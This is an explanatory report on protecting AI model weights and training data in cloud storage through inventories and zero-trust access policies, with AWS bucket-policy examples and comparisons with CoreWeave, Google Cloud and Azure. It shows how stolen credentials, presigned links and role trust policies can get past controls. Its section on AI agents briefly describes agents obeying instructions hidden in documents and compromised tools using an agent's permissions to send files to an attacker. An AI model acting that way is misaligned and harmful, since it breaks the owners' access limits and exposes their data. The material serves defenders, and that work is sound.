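# Inventory and zero-trust access control for AI model weights and training data in cloud storage

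## Model weights, training data and cloud storage: the basics

Inventory and zero-trust access control are two security measures for the files used to build and run an AI model. An inventory records the location, owner and permitted users of every model, dataset and copy that a developer holds. Zero-trust access control allows only listed accounts to reach a file, and the storage system checks every request, including those from the developer's own offices. AI developers often keep these files in cloud storage, on machines that they rent from a company such as Amazon or Google and reach over the internet.

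The most valuable of the files hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Training is slow and expensive. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that occupy thousands of processors for months. The finished weights, however, can be copied quickly and at little cost. Whoever has a copy can run the model on their own hardware, outside the developer's rules and monitoring, and can train it further. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that it happened.

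### The files and their size

Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, each of which is one learned number. In the common 16-bit format a parameter takes 2 bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes = 140 GB

A byte is 8 bits, so 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second moves that in just under 19 minutes, and a 10-gigabit link takes less than two. Real transfers are somewhat slower but still take only minutes. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), likewise describes the size of a stored model as "fairly modest" and no major obstacle to theft.

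Weights are conventionally stored at two bytes per parameter, but some large models use less. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) gives the size of its released weights as 1.56 TB, a little over half a byte per parameter. The weights are only about eleven times the size of those in the 70-billion-parameter example, although the model has forty times as many parameters. They would take about three and a half hours to cross the 1-gigabit link.

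Cloud storage holds a model's training checkpoints as well as its final weights. Long training runs often break down. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training at Meta with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken during training together with whatever the run needs to resume. Most of the extra data is optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* that optimizer state makes a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone.

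When a model is trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the checkpoint stores each weight at full precision (4 bytes) along with two running averages (4 bytes each), for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the resulting size for 70 billion parameters as 840 GB, which would take nearly two hours to transfer over the 1-gigabit link. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter because they include the 2-byte working copy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (about 2,000 GB) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, which is almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint is also more useful to a thief than the weights alone, because it contains what is needed to continue the training.

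A training run can also produce many checkpoints. When Andersen and colleagues saved an 18 GiB checkpoint of a small language model every 100 training steps, the run wrote 18 to 23 TB a day, or roughly a thousand saves. Even a far slower schedule leaves dozens of copies unless somebody deletes them. Large runs also split each checkpoint into pieces, one for each processor, so a single saved model can be thousands of files.

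Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, produces more files. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports saving two sets at each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run: 923 GB for resuming training, and about 225 GB of weights in a compact format for serving and testing. Both sets contain weights, but different people and programs need each one.

Datasets vary far more in size than models do. Andersen and colleagues worked with C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents that takes 460 GiB, and with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 short fine-tuning examples that takes between 11 and 20 MiB depending on the format and is small enough to email. A small fine-tuning set may still have taken months of paid expert work to produce, and a change to a few of its lines is hard to spot.

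### Buckets, requests and identities

Cloud providers sell several kinds of storage, and large files usually go in object storage, where a service keeps files in containers and delivers them over a web interface. Amazon S3, run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a widely used object storage service, and its terms have become common. AWS's *Creating, configuring, and working with Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* defines a bucket as a container and an object as a file with some descriptive data. A developer might keep the 140 GB of final weights from the example above in a bucket named "model-weights".

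To fetch the weights, a program sends an HTTP request that names the bucket and the object. HTTP is the protocol browsers use to load web pages. According to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, a browser can download an object if the owner has made it readable without identification. Otherwise, the sender has to prove who it is.

The sender of a request is a principal, which can be a person, a program's service account or a role. It proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, token or key. In S3 the usual credential is a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The sender's software signs the request with the secret key, and the service checks the signature. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that belongs to no single person, which approved people or programs take on when they need it and which gives them temporary credentials instead of a permanent password or key.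 A stolen temporary credential stops working when it expires, while a stolen permanent key works until somebody cancels it.

A principal that has proved its identity still needs permission. The service looks up the policies that apply to the principal and to the bucket, and refuses the request unless one of them allows it. The policy on the "model-weights" bucket might list two roles as principals, one for the serving software and one for release engineers.

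The sender's internet address affects an access decision only if a policy mentions it. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request carries the action, the object, the principal, data about the object, and data about the circumstances (the internet address, the client software, whether the connection is encrypted, and the time). The web servers that receive these requests are reachable from the open internet. AWS's *Zero Trust architectures* states that no part of the security for these requests depends on which network the sender can reach, and that AWS checks every signed request.

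An engineer in the office and a thief abroad with that engineer's key therefore send nearly the same request, and both signatures are valid. A company firewall doesn't stop the thief, because the bucket isn't behind it. AWS still recommends network limits as an extra boundary around the identity checks. In this example, a rule that accepts requests for the weights only from the developer's own network would stop the thief.

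### Zero trust and least privilege

The older model of security, perimeter security, uses tools such as firewalls to guard the edge of an organisation's network. A user who has logged in can then reach a broad range of systems inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the departure area then counts as trusted. An intruder who gets past the checkpoint can therefore move from system to system. Cloud services and remote work have made the model weaker, because much of what an organisation owns now lies outside any perimeter it could guard.

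Zero trust has replaced perimeter security in some systems, but more often it supplements it. The NIST guide defines it as a set of ideas for "enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on the assumption that the network is already compromised. In practice, this moves the access check from the edge of the network to the resource itself. The system checks who is making the request, whether that principal may do this to this file, and whether the circumstances should change the decision. A request from the company's own network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside it.

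A cloud bucket gives a developer part of zero trust automatically, because the storage service already checks each request at the resource. But Rose and colleagues want the decision to draw on the device's condition and past behaviour as well as identity, and a standard storage request doesn't include whether the sender's laptop is infected. Checking every request also doesn't help if the policy admits the whole company. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, though zero trust blocks access to everything else. In their example, an attacker who hijacks a human-resources account can still reach the employee database.

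NIST's glossary of security terms defines least privilege as restricting the access of users, and of programs acting for them, to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. For files in a bucket, this means limiting which objects each user or program can access, which actions it can take (reading, writing, deleting or listing) and for how long. A program that tests a new model, for example, needs to read one set of weights while the test runs, but doesn't need to overwrite them or read last year's checkpoints. With these limits, an attacker who takes over the program can steal only that model, whereas giving the program read access to every bucket, which takes less work to set up, could expose all the models.

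### The two controls and why each needs the other

Google's SAIF turns these principles into a list of controls, two of which are covered here. Under "Model and Data Inventory Management", Google's *Controls* asks that "all data, code, models, and transformation tools used in AI applications" be "inventoried and tracked". The entry for "Model and Data Access Controls" reads, "Minimize internal access to models, weights, datasets, etc. in storage and in production use." Google assigns both controls to the companies that create models and to any customer that stores them. The word "internal" means that the second control applies to the developer's own staff and programs as much as to outsiders.

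SAIF maps both controls to the same three risks, which Google defines as follows:

- Data poisoning is the alteration of training data to make a model worse, skew its results or plant a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off later. It can happen while the data sits in storage, and also before the developer collects it, where permissions on a bucket are no help.
- Model source tampering is interference with a model's code, its software dependencies or its weights. Write access to a bucket can be enough. Andersen and colleagues point out that Pickle, the default file format of the popular PyTorch software, can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, rules this out.
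- Model exfiltration is the unauthorised taking of a model. Google names insiders as a source of it, along with outsiders who have taken over insiders' accounts.

Access controls clearly apply to all three risks, since each involves somebody reading or changing a file. The case for the inventory is less direct. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* mentions inventory tracking only under source tampering, as a way to verify models and code across a company's systems, and does not explain how a list of files would prevent a theft.

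Copying model weights to another bucket can change who may read them. AWS's *Access control in Amazon S3* describes a bucket policy as a set of rules on one particular bucket. Suppose a release engineer who may read the "model-weights" bucket copies the weights to a second bucket, "scratch", to investigate a fault. The copy falls under the rules on "scratch", which may let every engineer in the company read it. The policy on "model-weights" is still in place and correct, but it doesn't control access to the copy. Unless someone has recorded the copy or goes looking for it, nobody knows that the policy on "scratch" needs fixing.

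An inventory alone is also not enough. It can show that a copy of the weights is in "scratch" and that only two roles should have access to it, but a request from a third role will still succeed until someone deletes the copy or tightens the policy.

Rose and colleagues advise organisations to survey their assets, users and data flows before moving to zero trust, and to update the survey regularly. Their main worry about gaps in the survey is that the system will refuse legitimate requests because it lacks information about them. For copies in storage, gaps tend instead to leave access too broad, and nobody complains about that. Rose and colleagues also concede that a complete inventory may be impossible, and suggest that organisations build the ability to identify and assess newly discovered assets quickly.

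Files get out of storage by four main routes, and inventory and access control work better against some than others. An attacker with stolen credentials makes requests that look legitimate, so the damage depends on how much the stolen account can access. Insiders don't need to steal credentials because they already have permission. A strict policy reduces the number of insiders with access, but not to zero, because someone has to run and repair the model.

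A misconfigured policy admits more people than its author intended. For example, AWS warns that an asterisk in the principal field gives anyone access. Buckets created since April 2023 block public access by default, but a policy can still give too many people inside the company access. Access policy helps least with forgotten copies. A checkpoint from a finished project keeps the permissions it had when people forgot about it, and no one will review them until the checkpoint turns up in an inventory or a breach.

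## How a storage access policy limits weights to named accounts

To limit an Amazon S3 bucket to named principals, a developer has to write a bucket policy that allows those principals and denies everyone else. Listing the permitted principals does not by itself keep others out, because AWS combines the bucket policy with the other policies that apply to a request.

### How Amazon S3 reaches a decision

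Two kinds of policy can allow a request: the bucket policy and an identity policy. An identity policy belongs to a principal and lists what that principal may do, such as "every S3 action on every bucket". An AWS account holds a customer's buckets, roles and bills, and a large company may have many accounts. The bucket and the principal are often in the same account.

For a request within one AWS account, AWS (2025) describes roughly these steps:

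1. The starting point is refusal. Only the root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with each AWS account, has access without a policy that allows it.
2. AWS collects every policy that applies to the request and looks for a deny. One matching deny ends the process, whatever the other policies allow.
3. AWS checks the organisation-wide rules, which must also allow the request.
4. AWS looks for an allow in the bucket policy or the identity policy.
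5. AWS checks any ceiling on the principal. A permissions boundary is a lasting ceiling on a user or role, and a session policy is a ceiling for one period of use.

An allow in either the bucket policy or the identity policy is enough to grant access, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025). If a bucket policy contains only a rule allowing one role to read the weights, an engineer in the same account whose identity policy allows every S3 action can still read them, because no rule denies the request.

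AWS's wording makes this easier to miss. The same page shows a bucket policy with a single allow for a user named Carlos, and describes it as giving access only to Carlos. But under the rule on that page, any colleague with a broad enough identity policy could open the bucket too.

AWS checks requests from another account more strictly. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two evaluations, one in the principal's account and one in the bucket's, and both must allow the request. An engineer with full S3 rights in a research account therefore can't read a bucket in the production account unless that bucket's policy allows it. A developer can get much of the benefit of a closed list by keeping the weights in a separate AWS account with very few identities.

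Older buckets may also grant access through access control lists, each a small set of permissions on a single object. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* explains that if another AWS account uploaded an object, that account may own it instead of the bucket's owner. The object's owner can then use the list to give others access. AWS now turns these lists off by default, and a deny from the bucket's owner overrides them.

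### A policy for one bucket

Suppose that a developer keeps its finished weights in a bucket named "weights-prod". Three roles need access. The training system uses training-writer to store new weights, the serving system uses serving-reader to load them, and a small team uses weights-admin to manage the bucket. This policy admits the three roles and refuses everyone else, along with any request from outside the company's network:

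```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "ServingReads", "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serving-reader" },
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod/*" },
    { "Sid": "TrainingWrites", "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/training-writer" },
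      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod/*" },
    { "Sid": "AdminManages", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [ "s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetBucketPolicy", "s3:PutBucketPolicy" ],
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-admin" },
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod" },
    { "Sid": "OnlyNamedRoles", "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "s3:*",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn": [
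        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/training-writer",
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serving-reader",
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-admin" ] } },
      "Resource": [ "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod", "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod/*" ] },
    { "Sid": "OnlyCompanyNetwork", "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "s3:*",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpcArn":
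        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:vpc/vpc-0a1b2c3d" } },
      "Resource": [ "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod", "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod/*" ] }
  ]
}
```

Each "Sid" is a label for one statement. The strings that begin with "arn" are AWS's full names for roles, buckets and networks, and 111122223333 stands for the AWS account number. GetObject reads a file and PutObject stores one.

In the OnlyNamedRoles statement, the asterisk applies the deny to everyone, and the condition exempts the three roles. AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* confirms that a "not equal" condition with several names takes effect only if none of them matches. AWS's *How to restrict Amazon S3 bucket access to a specific IAM role* (2016, updated 2025) recommends the same construction for sensitive buckets. An older element, NotPrincipal, also denies everyone except listed principals, but AWS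 now advises against it. It is hard to troubleshoot, and it always denies a role that has a permissions boundary, even if the role is listed.

OnlyCompanyNetwork refers to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the developer runs inside AWS. Its machines reach S3 through a private connection, and staff in the office can join the network through a VPN. A request over the public internet carries no VPC name, so it fails the test. AWS warns that denying requests by network can also block AWS's own services when they act on a customer's behalf, so the policy needs an exception for any such service the bucket depends on.

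The two denies have to be separate statements. AWS notes that multiple conditions in one statement combine with AND, so a single deny with both conditions would refuse only requests that come from an unlisted principal and from outside the network. It would not block requests from serving-reader, even from outside the network.

### Six requests

The table traces six attempts to read the weights. A match with either deny means refusal.

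| Sender of the request | OnlyNamedRoles | OnlyCompanyNetwork | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| serving-reader, inside the network | no match | no match | allowed |
| serving-reader, outside the network | no match | match | refused |
| Anonymous user on the internet | match | match | refused |
| Engineer with broad administrator rights, inside the network | match | no match | refused |
| Engineer who has taken on serving-reader, inside the network | no match | no match | allowed |
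| Stranger with a signed link from serving-reader, inside the network | no match | no match | allowed |

When the serving system loads the weights from inside the network, neither deny statement applies, and ServingReads allows the request. If a thief steals the same role's credentials and uses them from outside the network, ServingReads still applies, but OnlyCompanyNetwork denies the request, and a deny overrides an allow.

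The anonymous user's request is unsigned, so it has no principal name to compare with the list. AWS treats a "not equal" condition as true when the value is missing, so the deny applies. AWS would have refused this request by default, but the deny would still block it if somebody later added an allow for everyone by mistake.

The closed list needs a deny because the engineer with administrator rights has an identity policy that allows every S3 action. Without OnlyNamedRoles, that policy would be enough to read the weights. However, OnlyNamedRoles blocks only the engineer's direct requests. If the engineer can manage roles, they can give themselves permission to take on serving-reader. They could also delete serving-reader, create a new role with the same name, and attach an identity policy that lets it read the weights. The new role would pass OnlyNamedRoles because, as AWS explains, a role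 name in a condition still matches after such a swap.

An engineer with permission to take on the serving-reader role doesn't need any of this. Every role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. According to AWS documentation, requests made under a role carry the role's name and not the person's, so the bucket policy can't distinguish the engineer from the serving system. If the trust policy names a whole AWS account, any user in that account can take on the role if their own identity policy permits it, as advancedweb.hu's *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples* (2020) shows. A reviewer then has to read every user's identity policy to find out who can read "weights-prod".

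AWS offers some ways to identify the person behind a request. When staff sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees, their requests can include an individual identifier that a policy can check. According to AWS, a separate feature, S3 Access Grants, records the individual and the application in the access log.

A person with no AWS identity can still use a signed link, which is a web address containing a request that someone else signed in advance. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* calls these links bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who has one can use it. S3 checks the request against the permissions of the signer, which here was serving-reader. The holder could be a visitor or contractor on the company's network who found the link in a chat message.

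How long a link works depends on the signer's credentials. A link signed with a permanent user key can work for up to seven days. A link signed under a role stops working when the role's session ends, by default after an hour, even if the signer asked for longer. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* adds that the signer must still have permission when somebody uses the link, so removing serving-reader from the policy also disables the links it signed. S3 checks the expiry time only when a download starts, so a 140 GB download that starts one second before expiry will still finish unless the connection drops. A further deny statement can make links expire sooner, and AWS gives an example that refuses any signature more than ten minutes old.

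Links can also permit uploads. If training-writer signs an upload link for an existing file name, anyone with the link can replace the weights with another file. Each link covers one object, so a model split into hundreds of objects needs a separate link for each.

The real access list for "weights-prod" is therefore longer than the three roles in the policy. It includes everyone who may take on one of those roles, everyone who can edit the roles' trust policies, and anyone inside the network with a live link. Six traces can't cover every possible request, but automated tools can prove some statements about all the requests a policy would allow.

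The policy also doesn't limit what the three roles can do. OnlyNamedRoles exempts them from its deny, and an identity policy can add to the permissions in the bucket policy. If somebody gives serving-reader an identity policy that allows every S3 action, the role can overwrite the weights. To prevent this, the policy needs another deny statement that blocks serving-reader from every action except reading.

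### Who can change the policy, and how lockout happens

Anyone who can change the policy on "weights-prod" can read the weights by adding a role of their own. To change a bucket policy, a principal must have the PutBucketPolicy permission and belong to the AWS account that owns the bucket. Both deny statements in the example cover every S3 action, including PutBucketPolicy. So only weights-admin can edit the policy, and only from inside the network, provided that nobody has given PutBucketPolicy to the other two roles.

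Such a strict rule makes it easy to lock everyone out. If someone on the admin team mistypes one character of the network's name in OnlyCompanyNetwork, S3 treats every request as coming from the wrong network and refuses it. The serving system can't load the model, and weights-admin can't correct the mistake because S3 refuses that request too.

The root user can still view, replace or delete the policy, an exception AWS keeps so that owners can recover from a faulty one. AWS describes a repair in which the root user deletes the policy and another identity then writes a new one, but while the bucket has no policy, any engineer in the account with a broad identity policy can read the weights. It is safer for the root user to replace the faulty policy directly. Because the root user can change the policy, the developer needs to list the root credentials as a way to reach the weights and protect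 them as such.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out processors for AI work, combines policies differently. According to CoreWeave, a request must pass both the customer's organisation-wide access policy and the bucket's own policy, if it has one. If a bucket policy exists, CoreWeave refuses any request the policy doesn't mention. A bucket policy that only lists allowed principals therefore already shuts out everyone else, and the deny in OnlyNamedRoles would only guard against later mistakes.

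A CoreWeave bucket policy can't block changes to itself, because CoreWeave checks the permission to overwrite it against the organisation's rules alone. Anyone with that permission at organisation level can replace the policy on a weights bucket. This makes recovery from a lockout simpler than on AWS, where it may require the root user, but it can also give more people the power to open the bucket. CoreWeave advises customers to limit this permission to administrators.

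CoreWeave's documentation also tells customers not to make a bucket with model weights public, partly because the log of an anonymous download shows only an IP address, and the owner can't cut off one user without cutting off all of them. It includes a rule that lets a principal add new files but not overwrite existing ones, which suits a role such as training-writer. It warns that automatic clean-up rules bypass both layers of policy. A deny on deletion won't stop a clean-up rule from deleting old checkpoints, so the permission to set these rules needs the same care as the permission to delete files.

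### The encryption key as a second lock

A developer can encrypt the weights with a key it controls in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). Reading a file then requires permission to decrypt with that key as well as permission to read the object, so serving-reader needs both. The two permissions come from different policies.

Key policies follow a stricter rule than bucket policies. An identity policy is enough to grant access to most resources, but AWS lists KMS key policies and role trust policies as exceptions that must explicitly allow access themselves. An engineer who has every S3 permission but isn't mentioned in the key policy can't decrypt the file.

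The arrangement works best when different people control the bucket and the key. In the example, weights-admin can rewrite the bucket policy to give itself read permission, but it still can't decrypt the weights if a separate team controls the key and hasn't given it permission to use it. If one administrator manages both, encryption adds much less protection. Encryption also doesn't protect copies, because S3 decrypts the file before delivering it to serving-reader, and whoever uses that role can store the decrypted file anywhere. A signed link from serving-reader also gives its holder the benefit of that role's permission to use the key.

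Encryption keys can also cause access problems. *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a blog post on AWS permissions, mentions a team whose storage request ran into trouble because of a key policy it had forgotten. Under the same stricter rule, a faulty key policy can lock out its own administrators, and the advancedweb.hu article notes that they then have to ask AWS support to restore control. If the key is lost, the weights encrypted with it can't be recovered.

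### Rules for the whole organisation

The two deny statements on "weights-prod" do not protect copies in other buckets, such as "scratch". Organisation-wide rules partly solve this problem, because they apply to every bucket in the accounts they cover, including buckets nobody has recorded.

AWS has two types of organization policy that limit access. A service control policy limits what principals in a company's AWS accounts can do. A resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the resources in those accounts, including principals from outside them. Neither type grants access, and if either blocks a request, a bucket administrator can't override it. According to AWS, a service control policy also restricts the root users of the accounts it covers.

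To protect weights, a company could write a resource control policy that denies access to every principal outside the company. Outsiders could not read the copy of the weights in the "scratch" bucket, even if someone made the bucket public by mistake. Colleagues could still read it, because a rule that has to work for every bucket in the company must be fairly loose.

A policy can also restrict signed links. AWS's *Additional guardrails* includes a resource control policy that refuses signatures more than 15 minutes old in every bucket, except for principals with a particular tag. A third example from AWS limits the private networks from which people with outside logins can assume roles. It refuses requests that arrive over a private connection from the wrong network but leaves requests over the public internet to other rules, so it may cover less than its title suggests.

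Resource control policies don't cover AWS's own services, or resources in the organisation's management account, which a company uses to administer its other accounts. Service control policies don't restrict the principals in that account either, so a developer has good reason to keep weights out of it.

### Temporary credentials and approval by a second person

When a person or program takes on a role, the session lasts an hour by default. Credentials that AWS supplies to its rented machines last up to about six hours. A program can also attach a session policy, which limits the session to permissions that both the role and the policy allow. A session of serving-reader could therefore be limited to reading only one model.

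Whether this narrowing works depends on how the bucket policy is written. In the example, ServingReads names the role in its "Principal" field, so session policies apply as expected. A developer could instead write a seemingly equivalent policy that allows everyone, with a condition that the principal must be serving-reader. AWS notes that session policies and permissions boundaries don't limit this kind of allow unless they contain an explicit deny. A session meant for one model could then read every model.

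A stricter arrangement gives people no standing access. An engineer who needs to examine the production weights requests access with a reason, and a second person approves it. Software then adds the engineer to serving-reader's trust policy for a fixed time, perhaps an hour. An AWS policy can check the time of each request, so the permission can expire even if the software fails to remove it. Credentials issued before the permission expires keep working until their session ends.

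Requiring approval considerably reduces the number of people who can access the weights at any given time. On a typical day, no engineer can assume the serving-reader role, so stealing an engineer's laptop doesn't give a thief access to the weights. But an hour of access is ample time to copy them, so the approver has to judge the person and the purpose before access begins. The approval software is also a target because it needs permission to edit the trust policy, and an attacker who controls it can approve their own access.

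### AI agents as principals

AI agents now send storage requests too, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. An agent needs AWS credentials like any other program, and a coding assistant on an engineer's computer usually uses the engineer's credentials.

In an April 2026 post, AWS advises customers to assume that an AI agent may use every permission it has. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so a reviewer can't list its requests in advance as they could by reading a conventional program. It may misunderstand a task or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. AWS also describes a compromised tool that uses the agent's permissions to read sensitive files and sends them to an attacker. Engineers often have broad permissions because they are expected to use judgement, but an agent with the same permissions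 can make thousands of requests in seconds.

If an engineer who has taken on serving-reader starts a coding assistant in the same session, the assistant can read the production weights, because the bucket policy treats their requests the same. When an agent works through one of the MCP servers that AWS runs, AWS adds a marker to its requests that the caller can't forge. AWS gives an example of an organisation-wide rule that uses this marker to refuse all such requests. The marker adds little protection for "weights-prod". When an AWS service makes a request on somebody's behalf, AWS doesn't pass on the name of the original private network, so OnlyCompanyNetwork would probably refuse these requests already.

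An agent that runs commands directly on the engineer's computer is harder to control. Its requests bypass the MCP server and carry no marker, and they come from inside the company network. AWS acknowledges that markers don't help in this case, so permissions have to limit what the agent can do. AWS recommends giving agents separate roles, with narrower permissions than the equivalent roles for people and a permissions boundary. In the example, no agent role would appear in OnlyNamedRoles, and engineers would not keep a session of serving-reader open on a machine where an agent runs.

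### Named lists and attribute rules

OnlyNamedRoles identifies principals one by one. An attribute-based rule instead admits any principal with a certain property, such as membership of a team, and can also depend on a label on the data. On AWS, the attributes are usually tags, which are pairs such as "team: serving" or "sensitivity: high". For example, a rule might let principals tagged "team: serving" read any file labeled "stage: production".

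Attribute rules are easier to maintain at scale than lists of named accounts. CoreWeave points out that policies can stay the same as staff join and leave, because a company only has to change a person's group in its staff directory. A named list across hundreds of buckets needs hundreds of edits, and it is easy to miss one. CoreWeave also limits a bucket policy to 20 KB, which holds a few hundred names at most. If a rule for the whole organisation refers to a label on the weights, a copy that keeps the label can stay protected in a new bucket.

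With a named list, fewer people can change who has access. Under an attribute rule, anyone who can edit the staff directory or set a tag can add a reader without editing the bucket policy. AWS similarly advises customers who use its exception for signed links to consider who controls the tags. A list of three roles is also easier to check by eye than an attribute rule, which has to be compared with the current attributes of every principal.

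Small errors in attributes can also remove protection without warning. AWS tag values are case-sensitive, so a rule that denies access to files tagged "Restricted" does not cover a file tagged "restricted", nor does it cover an untagged file. A rule that denies access unless the tag is "public" blocks access in both cases. On CoreWeave, a rule that admits a group starts by covering everyone, then uses a condition to narrow access. CoreWeave warns customers always to include a condition that limits such a rule to their own organisation, because without one the bucket can be open to the internet.

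A named list is the better choice for finished weights, because few principals need them and their theft can't be undone. Training datasets are a better fit for attribute rules, because a developer may have thousands of them, used by many teams. The two can work together, with a named list as the outer limit and attribute rules limiting which files each role can read. They also differ less than they seem to, because a role on a named list works like a group, and its trust policy may let in a whole team from the staff directory. Somebody has to keep reviewing that membership, every six months under some guidance.

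### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have counterparts for most of these parts, though they don't combine them in the same way.

| Function | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for files | S3 bucket | Cloud Storage bucket | Blob container in a storage account |
| Identity for a program | Role | Service account | Managed identity |
| Permission to read | Bucket or identity policy | IAM allow policy | Role assignment |
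| Explicit refusal | Deny statement | IAM deny policy | Deny assignment |
| Network limit | Condition in a policy | VPC Service Controls | Storage firewall, private endpoint |
| Signed link | Presigned URL | Signed URL | Shared access signature |
| Time-limited access with approval | Roles plus separate software | Privileged Access Manager | Privileged Identity Management |

Cloud providers differ most in how they handle explicit deny rules. On Google Cloud, customers can attach a deny policy to a project, a folder or the whole organisation, but not to a single bucket. On Azure, customers can't write deny assignments directly, and permissions granted at a higher level, such as a whole subscription, also apply to the containers below it. A developer on Azure therefore keeps the list of accounts with access short mainly by granting few permissions at the higher levels, which is easiest when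 the weights have their own subscription.

Azure also lets anyone with a storage account key bypass the list of named accounts. Each storage account comes with two such keys, which give access to everything in it regardless of role assignments, unless the owner turns off key access. A signed link made with one of these keys can cover the whole storage account and last for years. Microsoft exposed internal data through such a link.

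## How an inventory of models and data is built and kept current

The policy on "weights-prod" covers only that bucket. To protect every copy of the weights, the developer also has to know which other buckets contain copies, who put them there and who should be able to read them. An inventory keeps this information in one place.

### What one record contains

A record describes one copy of a model or dataset. The table shows a possible record for the finished weights in "weights-prod". S3 Inventory, an AWS tool that lists the contents of a bucket on a schedule, can fill in part of the record. The last column is based on the fields described in AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory*.

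| Field | Record for the copy in "weights-prod" | What an S3 listing supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | prod-70b, version 3 | The file's name |
| Content hash | SHA-256 hash of each file | A fingerprint called an ETag |
| Location | "weights-prod", account 111122223333 | The bucket and file name |
| Owner | Release engineering team | The AWS account that owns the file |
| Sensitivity | Highest (unreleased weights) | Nothing |
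| Permitted principals | training-writer, serving-reader, weights-admin | Old-style access control lists only |
| Lineage | Last checkpoint of run 12, trained on datasets A and B | Nothing |
| Deletion date | 30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it | A date, if an automatic clean-up rule applies |

A content hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The hash therefore identifies a copy of the weights even if somebody has renamed the file.

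The permitted principals are those that should have access, and they may differ from those the bucket's policy admits. A reviewer who compares the two can find a role that somebody added without approval. If dataset B turns out to contain poisoned examples, the developer can use lineage to find every model trained on it.

A listing does not fill in the fields that need human judgement. *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's own practice, notes that a computer can record which file a training job used, but a person has to explain why. It also warns that people mistype labels, and recommends that they label data while writing the code that collects it, when they still remember the reasons.

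A model may consist of hundreds of files, so the inventory is easier to read with one record per copy of the model than with one per file. Each record has an attached list of the copy's files and their hashes. A training run that saves dozens of checkpoints can likewise have one record, with the same owner and deletion rule for all of them.

An inventory of weights would also be useful to a thief, because it lists where the weights are stored and which accounts can read them. AWS points out that anyone who can read the bucket where S3 delivers its listings can see every field in them. Novak and colleagues recommend letting the whole company read most descriptions of data, so that staff can find datasets to reuse, but restricting access to detailed lists of the files behind a model. Access to the locations of unreleased weights needs to be at least as restricted.

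### Registration, listings and logs

Records can come from the team that makes a file, from a scheduled listing of storage, or from logs of what happened there.

A team that registers its own files produces the fullest records. On Google Cloud, it can use Vertex AI Model Registry, which tracks models' versions, evaluation results and deployment status. According to Curry and Beanish's *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, the registry connects to Dataplex Universal Catalog, which also covers datasets and can record owners and sensitivity labels. Registration misses any copy that its maker forgot to register or wanted to hide. Developers can make forgetting less likely by having the training software register each model as it saves the files. The registry also needs protection, since attackers have targeted MLflow, a widely used open-source registry.

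Scheduled listings include files that nobody registered. S3 Inventory delivers a list daily or weekly, though the first can take up to 48 hours. CoreWeave's *Inventory Reporting* describes a similar daily or weekly service. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports S3 Inventory* (2026) announced in April that S3 Inventory also covers directory buckets, a faster kind of storage.

The developer has to set up S3 Inventory for each bucket, so it won't list the contents of a bucket nobody knows about. Building an inventory therefore starts with a list of accounts and buckets. Google's Cloud Asset Inventory provides this list for Google Cloud, along with access policies and up to 35 days of changes. Google's AI Protection shows a company's AI models and data in one dashboard.

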